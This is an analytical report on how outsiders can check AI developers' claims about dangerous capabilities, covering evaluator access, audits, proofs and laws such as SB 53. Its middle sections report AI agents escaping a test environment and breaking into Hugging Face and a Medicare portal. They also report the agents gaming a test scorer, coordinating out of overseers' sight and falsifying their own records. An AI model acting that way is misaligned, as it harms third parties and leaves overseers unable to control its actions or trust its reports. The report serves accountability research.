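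Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes with filters switched off. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further. White-box access gives full access to its internal workings. They suggest that white-box access may suit models with "step-changes in capabilities", which is close to how Anthropic described Mythos Preview. AISI's published cyber tests needed only black-box access. That is enough to demonstrate an attack, but if evaluators fail to produce one, deeper access would make that result more convincing, because they could look for abilities that ordinary requests don't bring out.

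Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The model's running time also matters. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept finding new exploits, while Opus 4.6 had almost stopped finding them after 30 minutes.

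Information from the developer can show an outside evaluator that its test was too weak. If a company's staff got a model to solve 80% of a set of tasks and the evaluator got it to solve only 40%, the evaluator knows that its method is at fault. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was useful, but METR could not check it without OpenAI's full internal reports.

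An evaluator must also be free to publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend non-disclosure agreements as one way to protect companies' secrets, but a broad agreement could also prevent an embarrassing result from being published, as it could for Glasswing's partners. Ziegler wrote in May that XBOW could "finally" share its results, about two months after Anthropic invited it to test the model. Readers would have learned more if the terms of the agreement had been published.

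### Biology and the trial with novices

Evaluators can publish details of a software flaw once users have installed a patch, but instructions for making a dangerous pathogen may stay dangerous indefinitely, so evaluators may never be able to publish their most convincing evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed test transcripts could reveal hazardous information about particular pathogens, and suggest removing such passages or sharing the reports only with evaluators that have strong security.

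As a result, readers often get only a summary. AISI, for example, reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. Even if that is right, a novice may not be able to turn good advice into successful laboratory work.

A randomised trial can test this without publishing anything dangerous, because researchers need to report only how many people succeeded. In Hong and colleagues' trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed the core laboratory task, compared with 6.6% of those without AI help. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent four and five people.

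The trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish the task, but too few people succeeded to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. At the upper end, AI would have nearly doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

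The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now more than a year old. The result is a good reason to doubt that high scores on written biology tests translated into much practical help for novices at that time. It provides little evidence about Astra, which OpenAI treats as High in biology as a precaution, or about what an experienced biologist could do with any of these models. A new trial would have to be quicker as well as larger, because if it takes a year to plan, run and publish, developers will again have replaced the models it tested.

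## Incidents, and who disclosed them

Controlled tests don't establish how much harm a model can do to real organisations. An actual attack is better evidence, but outsiders first have to learn about it. What they can check depends a good deal on whether the developer or the victim tells them.

### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, describes hacking the company had detected two months earlier. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The attackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's boldest claim was that the attack ran "without substantial human intervention". Press reports put the AI's share of the work at 90%.

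Anthropic described the targets by type, such as financial institutions and government agencies, but did not name them. It also left out indicators of compromise, the traces of an attacker (such as internet addresses) that other organisations can look for in their own records. SC Media noted that the report did not explain how Anthropic had identified the group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated the claim. No victim appears to have publicly confirmed it either.

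Security researchers soon objected to Anthropic's report. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that others called the report "made up" or accused Anthropic of overstating the incident. One consultant's verdict, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, was "90% Flex 10% Value".

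In response, Anthropic employee Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, shared some of the critics' concerns about transparency but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques does little to weaken Anthropic's main claim, that an AI had done most of the work, because this could be true even if the methods weren't new. The missing indicators are a bigger problem. Organisations that received them privately could check whether the same attacker had targeted them, but the public heard nothing about the results. Their silence is hard to interpret for the same reasons as the Glasswing partners' silence.

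Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts about a figure that would be hard to confirm even with a victim's help. A victim's logs record what an attacker did on its systems, but they rarely show whether a person or a program decided to do it. Anthropic could judge this much better because it had the attackers' conversations with Claude. The percentage also depends on what is counted. Suppose the model carries out 990 of 1,000 steps, while a person chooses the target and approves the other ten. The attack is 99% autonomous by number of steps, although the person makes the most important decisions.

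Victims can't easily expose an exaggerated report of this kind. An organisation that finds no intruder in its logs can't contradict Anthropic, because it may not have been among the 30 targets. A victim can much more easily expose a developer that plays an attack down, since one organisation with good records can show that something happened.

### How two companies found the same breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had informed the police, but it did not know which model the attacker had used.

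The model turned out to be OpenAI's. The company had been running agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves) on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws, and the agents had escaped from the test environment. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents get from the test environment to the internet, and an internal OpenAI team notices instances of this |
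| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affects OpenAI's data |
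| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their reports |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) instead dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. Whichever date is right, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were the attackers when it first contacted Hugging Face.

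Records from both companies linked OpenAI's agents to the breach at Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see the damage in its logs but not who had caused it. On 20 July, OpenAI, which did not know about the damage, found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach, and its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

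OpenAI was also lucky to look when it did, because the alert on 19 July was about an attack on its own systems that, by its account, had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received this alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the server name, but that would probably have taken longer.

### How OpenAI's account changed

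On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement did not mention the signs staff had seen in May and June. OpenAI described those signs in its August report and conceded that some "could have triggered an earlier response".

Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew "as far back as late May" that its models were getting onto the internet. One team did know, but OpenAI wrote that even in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Both accounts can be right, because a warning may reach only part of a company. When a developer says it was unaware of a danger, it helps to ask which of its staff were unaware.

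OpenAI also disclosed more over time. On 28 July it added that its models had used other people's accounts on four outside services. The next day Hugging Face published its reconstruction, and Emily Forlini of Fortune contrasted the two companies' openness in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI was still investigating, so some of the difference in detail is understandable. But Forlini pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's 37-page report in August also left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

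The August report did contain embarrassing details. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 secrets (such as passwords and keys) stored on OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face had reasons to present itself well too. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company said that the only customer content the intruder had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. That is reassuring for its customers, but it rests largely on Hugging Face's own logs.

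Hugging Face's first announcement is the more independent one, because the company wrote it before knowing who was behind the attack. By the end of July, OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for defenders and had contributed to its reconstruction of the incident. OpenAI's statement also included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. A victim working with the company responsible may be slower to criticise it, though none of this suggests that Hugging Face changed its findings.

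### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR, the outside evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

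Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their test, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had instead said in July that the models broke in to steal the solutions, and Hugging Face's reconstruction reached the same conclusion.

METR has better evidence on this point than the victim, Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see which files the intruder took, while Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. That reasoning is more direct evidence of why a model acts than a list of files, though it is an imperfect guide.

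As far as Wijk and colleagues understood, OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. A high score in those runs might therefore have reflected cheating. AISI had also found cheating in its own cyber tests.

More data improved the investigation. On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word the agents often used, referred to a phase of a project, when it was actually part of an agent's name.

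The final collection covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. The three investigators couldn't read all of it, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They acknowledged that the model had made errors they did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues found that the attacking agents had falsified small parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts. They saw no sign of larger alterations but could not rule them out.

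Under the scope agreed with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues did not assess how far the security breach extended, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its own investigation was sound. They can't vouch for OpenAI's report, which they did not see before publication. They also could not run the internal research model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough inquiry requires, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar behaviour.

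OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad terms of the engagement, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where they said otherwise, the cuts had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had affected some judgement calls in drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

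The terms give readers more reason to be cautious about what METR left out than to distrust what it reported. METR's account of the motive corrected OpenAI's public statement, and OpenAI did not prevent METR from publishing it.

### The Medicare portal and the tests involving Irregular

Hugging Face detected its intruder within days. In another case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI found out in August. The Australian government found out on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI did.

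OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what its agent had done. But during the delay, the government couldn't look for damage unless it had noticed the access on its own. A victim can discover an incident from its logs only if somebody looks at them and recognises the problem. Hugging Face used an automated AI system to sort security alerts, but many organisations have nothing comparable.

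Contractors can be another source of evidence. Irregular, the security firm that tested Astra, was involved in several test incidents with different developers' models. Google confirmed its part only after the press reported it. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. Dubach also defends companies that correct their accounts openly, since a dated correction keeps a record of what they knew at each stage.

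A contractor that runs a test may hold its own record of what the model did, in which case the developer doesn't control all the evidence. If it works for several developers, it can also see whether one discloses a kind of failure that another has kept quiet about. But those developers are its customers, and it may have promised them confidentiality. The AI Security Institute, which doesn't depend on developers for income, published its own report on unauthorised behaviour by agents during its cyber tests.

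Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, covered breaches of three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Hugging Face case may have prompted the two companies to search their records, or OpenAI's earlier admission may have made it easier for them to make their own. Either way, a victim's disclosure about one developer may have led to disclosures about others.

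### What one incident says about the next

Unlike most of the controlled tests, the Hugging Face breach involved a real company with a security team. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's production systems, so such an attack is possible. Hugging Face also detected the attack and cut it off, so its defences were of some use. The breach is not direct evidence about Astra or about Mythos Preview, which wasn't involved.

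It is much harder to say how often such attacks will happen. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym tests, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. If the total was 20,000, that is 3.5%. But the agents recruited one another, so it makes more sense to treat the attack as one event than as 700 independent decisions. Calculating a rate would require the number of comparable tests that developers have run without an incident, which they have not published.

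The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products, and some of the tasks were impossible. Forlini reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but METR's investigation did not cover this claim. Customers might therefore face a much lower risk than OpenAI's test environment did, but a criminal who deliberately directs such agents at a target might do more damage.

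The number of known incidents is also lower than the true number, because an incident becomes public only if somebody detects it and then discloses it. If people detect half of all incidents and disclose half of those, four public cases represent about 16 real ones. If both shares are 90%, four public cases represent about five real ones. Nobody knows the shares. A rise in public cases may mean only that companies have started looking harder.

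A period without incidents is weak evidence of safety for similar reasons. If a dangerous model led to an average of one attack a year, at random times, and every attack became public, the chance of seeing none in *t* years would be e<sup>−*t*</sup>, or 61% for six months. A reader who initially thought the model was equally likely to be dangerous or to never cause an attack should then lower the probability of danger from 50% to 38% after six quiet months. After three quiet years, the probability of danger would be about 5%. If only half of the attacks became public, six quiet months would lower it only to 44%.

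The record of the most recent months deserves the least weight, because disclosures arrive late. On 1 July 2026, the public had not yet heard about the breaches that had occurred in Anthropic's tests since April, the OpenAI agents that reached the internet in May, or the access to the Medicare portal in June. The apparent quiet that spring was therefore weak evidence that developers had exaggerated their warnings.

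## Disclosure terms, audits and laws that would make claims checkable

Outsiders learned of most of these incidents only when a company disclosed them, and they learn about a restricted model's abilities in much the same way. Better contracts, outside audits and laws against misleading statements could make checking claims depend less on what companies choose to reveal. So far, most of these measures are meant to catch developers who make a model sound safer than it is, and few would catch a developer who exaggerates a danger.

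### What a partner would have to publish

A partner's report counts as a test if readers can tell what the partner scanned, what the model found and whether another model would have found it too. That requires the following:

| What the partner publishes | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates | Whether customers and other testers have the same model |
| Code scanned, and earlier scans of it | Whether other tools had already removed the easy flaws |
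| Harness and staff time | How much of the work the tools and people did |
| Cost and number of runs | Whether a cheaper model could have made more attempts |
| Reports received, and the share that were valid and new | The false-positive rate |
| Severity on the partner's own scale | How many flaws the owner of the code considers serious |
| Another model's results on the same code | Whether the new model is better |
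| Financial ties to the developer | What the partner might lose by being critical |
| The contract's terms on publication | Whether the partner could have published a bad result |

Three partners have already released some of this information, but none of them released all of it. Mozilla rated flaws on its own scale, Palo Alto Networks gave a false-positive rate, and Cloudflare ran other models through its harness.

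The contract should let a partner publish unfavourable results once patches are out. The developer could still ask the partner to remove specific security details, and the partner could tell readers that it had removed them.

A partner should also announce a comparison before running it. Suppose 20 partners each compare a new model with another that is equally good, and by luck the new model looks better in half of the tests. If only those ten partners publish, readers will see ten favourable reports and no unfavourable ones.

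Some evidence will have to stay private, but a reviewer can say which conclusions depend on it. METR tries to do this throughout its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report. METR also states that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

### Two partners with 100 flaws each

Suppose two partners each report that a new model found 100 valid flaws in their software. Partner A publishes only that number. Partner B ran the new model and an older one on the same copy of its code, with the same harness and budget, and its engineers judged the reports without knowing which model had written them.

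| | Partner A, new model | Partner B, new model | Partner B, older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Not published | 125 | 80 |
| Valid flaws | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| High severity | Not published | 10 | 8 |
| Cost | Not published | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Partner A's report shows that the new model found 100 real flaws. But the older model might have found 10 of them or all 100, so the report doesn't support a claim that the new model is better.

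Partner B's report supports that claim, at least for Partner B's own code. If both models found 35 of the same flaws, the new model alone found another 65 and the older model alone found another five. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but flaws often come in clusters, so Partner B should repeat the runs. The new model's reports were also correct 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the older model's.

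The evidence of greater danger is weaker. The new model found ten high-severity flaws and the older one found eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer could fairly cite Partner B's report to claim that its model finds more flaws, but not that it finds many more high-severity ones.

### What can wait until the patches are out

Delaying part of a report protects users. If a partner announced 40 unpatched flaws in one type of router, attackers would know where to look even without the details. The partner could still immediately publish the model version, the harness, the cost and the ratio between the two models' results, because none of this identifies a particular product. Counts for each product could follow once patches are out. The contract should set a final date for publishing the full report, so that one slow patch can't delay it indefinitely.

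A total pooled across 50 companies is of little use to an attacker because it hides which products are weak. But readers need to know how many companies contributed, how they counted flaws and the median number per company. With a median, readers could have judged whether a few large companies accounted for most of the 129,000 flaws in Anthropic's October figures.

Frequent updates to a combined total can reveal one company's count. If ten partners together report 4,000 unpatched flaws one month, and the total rises to 4,900 after another company joins, readers may infer that the newcomer has about 900. Adding new partners in groups makes each one's count harder to infer.

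### The January 2026 audit proposal

A disclosure form still depends on the partner's honesty, and it can't show what happened inside the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would be private organisations, some of them non-profits, and a lead auditor could hire specialists for parts of the work. Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would probably get more work if companies adopted the idea.

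The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model from the outside, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, computing records, decision records and staff | Expected by mid-2026 |
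| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full internal workings of all models, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough about systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for powerful models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They concede that audits at these levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find deliberate fraud.

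An AAL-2 audit could still have settled several disputes about Mythos Preview. Auditors at this level repeat a sample of the company's own tests, so they could have rerun the Firefox exploit test. They could also have compared the tests Anthropic ran with those it reported. Records of the release decision might have shown how far the company withheld the model because of running costs rather than danger.

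The proposal covers whole companies because auditing one model can mislead. An auditor might examine a public model while the company uses a riskier one internally. A new tool or a relaxed filter can also make an audit out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the main assumptions behind them stop being true.

Companies would normally pay their auditors, as Anthropic paid the firms that reviewed its findings. To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose financial ties and would impose a waiting period on people moving between an audit firm and a developer. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

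These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it as long as the company chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could contribute to a common fund that assigns their auditors, so an auditor would not lose its next contract for being critical.

Good access also can't make up for a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested.

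### Proving a score without showing the model

Two technologies could let an evaluator prove a test result while the developer keeps its model secret and the evaluator keeps its questions secret. The first uses a chip with a sealed area that even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read:

1. The developer loads an encrypted model into the sealed area, and the evaluator loads an encrypted test.
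2. The chip computes hashes of the model, the test and the program that will run them.
3. It runs the test and releases only the score.
4. It signs the score and the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
5. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key.

Such chips are already on sale. Their main weakness is that everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the seal. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these chips, sometimes by tampering with the hardware. The developer often owns or rents the computers that run its model, so it may have the physical access that tampering requires.

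The second technology, a zero-knowledge proof, relies on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, much like Anthropic's hashes of unpatched flaws. It then produces a proof that the committed model gives certain answers to certain questions. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the numbers that make up the model.

Producing these proofs takes a lot of computing. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes. If one such proof covered 2,000 tokens, a run of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's network tests, would need 50,000 proofs. Producing them one after another would take about 17 months, or longer for the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore more practical today for short question-and-answer tests on small models than for simulated attacks.

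Both methods also leave the same gaps. They prove which model was tested, but not that customers get the same one. A developer could run 20 tests and publish only the proof of the result it likes best. A proof can't make up for weak elicitation or for test answers that were in the model's training data.

### Does SB 53 cover exaggeration?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a law against false claims about dangerous AI. It bars developers of the most powerful models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. The wording doesn't distinguish overstating a risk from understating it, so in principle it covers both.

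In practice, the act would rarely cover an exaggerated warning about hacking. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight, so a warning that criminals could use a model as a hacking tool may fall outside the definition. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described catastrophic risks as low. OpenAI's Critical level, which covers attacks without human help, is closer to the act's definition.

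The act also exempts a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. This makes "we cannot rule it out" very hard to challenge, because a prosecutor would have to show that the company had no reasonable basis for its doubt.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that a company broke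 a commitment.

In February, Fortune reported an early accusation under the act. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High risk in cybersecurity. Although the accusation is not a court finding, it shows how the act can discourage exaggeration, because a company that rates its model as dangerous is now legally required to apply the safeguards it promised in its framework.

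### Audit duties and statements to investors

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to encourage outside evaluation and give evaluators legal protection. It also noted that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, too late to help check the 2026 claims about Mythos Preview or Astra.

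The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than SB 53. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators for models that may pose systemic risks. They can skip this step if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they start looking early and still can't find a suitable evaluator. The code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely, so a company could comply with a fairly shallow test.

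US securities law covers exaggeration more directly, because investors can lose money when a company overstates what its product can do. Rule 10b-5 bars false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling shares, and it applies to private companies too. Anyone suing under it must generally show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about its truth. But investors don't have to prove intent if the important false statement is in the document a company files when it sells shares to the public.

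A claim about Mythos Preview in Anthropic's share-offering documents would deserve more weight than the same claim in a blog post. Vague boasts often escape liability because courts assume investors don't rely on them. A company takes a greater legal risk by writing that its model found 1,094 confirmed serious flaws than by calling the model a "step change".

US regulators have punished exaggeration about AI before. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about how they used AI. Those cases were simpler than a dispute over whether a model is dangerous, because the main question was whether the firms used AI as they had said.

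### Protection for people inside the company

Employees may know that a public warning is exaggerated long before an auditor could find out. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks when they report a violation of the act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Violations include misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act's protection doesn't cover partners' employees, or reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

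That last omission soon became relevant. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

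An SEC rule gives staff at partner companies some protection by forbidding confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the regulator. An engineer at a Glasswing partner who thought Anthropic had misled investors could tell the SEC, whatever the partner's contract said, though the public might not hear about it for years.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

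On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

California accuses OpenAI of understating a danger, alleging that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

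These are allegations, and at least one is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August timeline, OpenAI says it linked an alert on its own systems to the breach, which Hugging Face had already made public.

The complaint also uses OpenAI's warnings against the company. It alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous", and CBS News reported that Bonta pointed to almost a decade of company warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. This makes it more plausible that fear of liability could lead companies to understate a danger, because a developer's lawyers can now point to a real case. The complaint doesn't show that any developer has toned down a warning.

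Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that California wants the court to order better monitoring and safer testing, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000 for 80 incidents, but $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers counted as a violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it calls risky.

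California's case against OpenAI might be useful mainly for the evidence it produces. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order the company to hand over more, though a settlement might keep much of it private.

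California's Unfair Competition Law might also apply to an exaggerated warning. The California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes the law as deliberately broad, covering unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A developer that invented a danger to sell a security product could be liable. Proving that it invented the danger would require evidence of what it knew, which outside critics lack.

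### What became of the September pledges

In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic will pay for it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture's arrangement seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own criteria,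 which call for evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it, as reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined cuts, but METR can question them in public.

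METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the top two levels can publish without Anthropic's approval, but those at the lowest can't. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's rights later. For now, Anthropic can block it from publishing, so silence from SecureBio can be read much like silence from a Glasswing partner in April.

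OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, the day California sued, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
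- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

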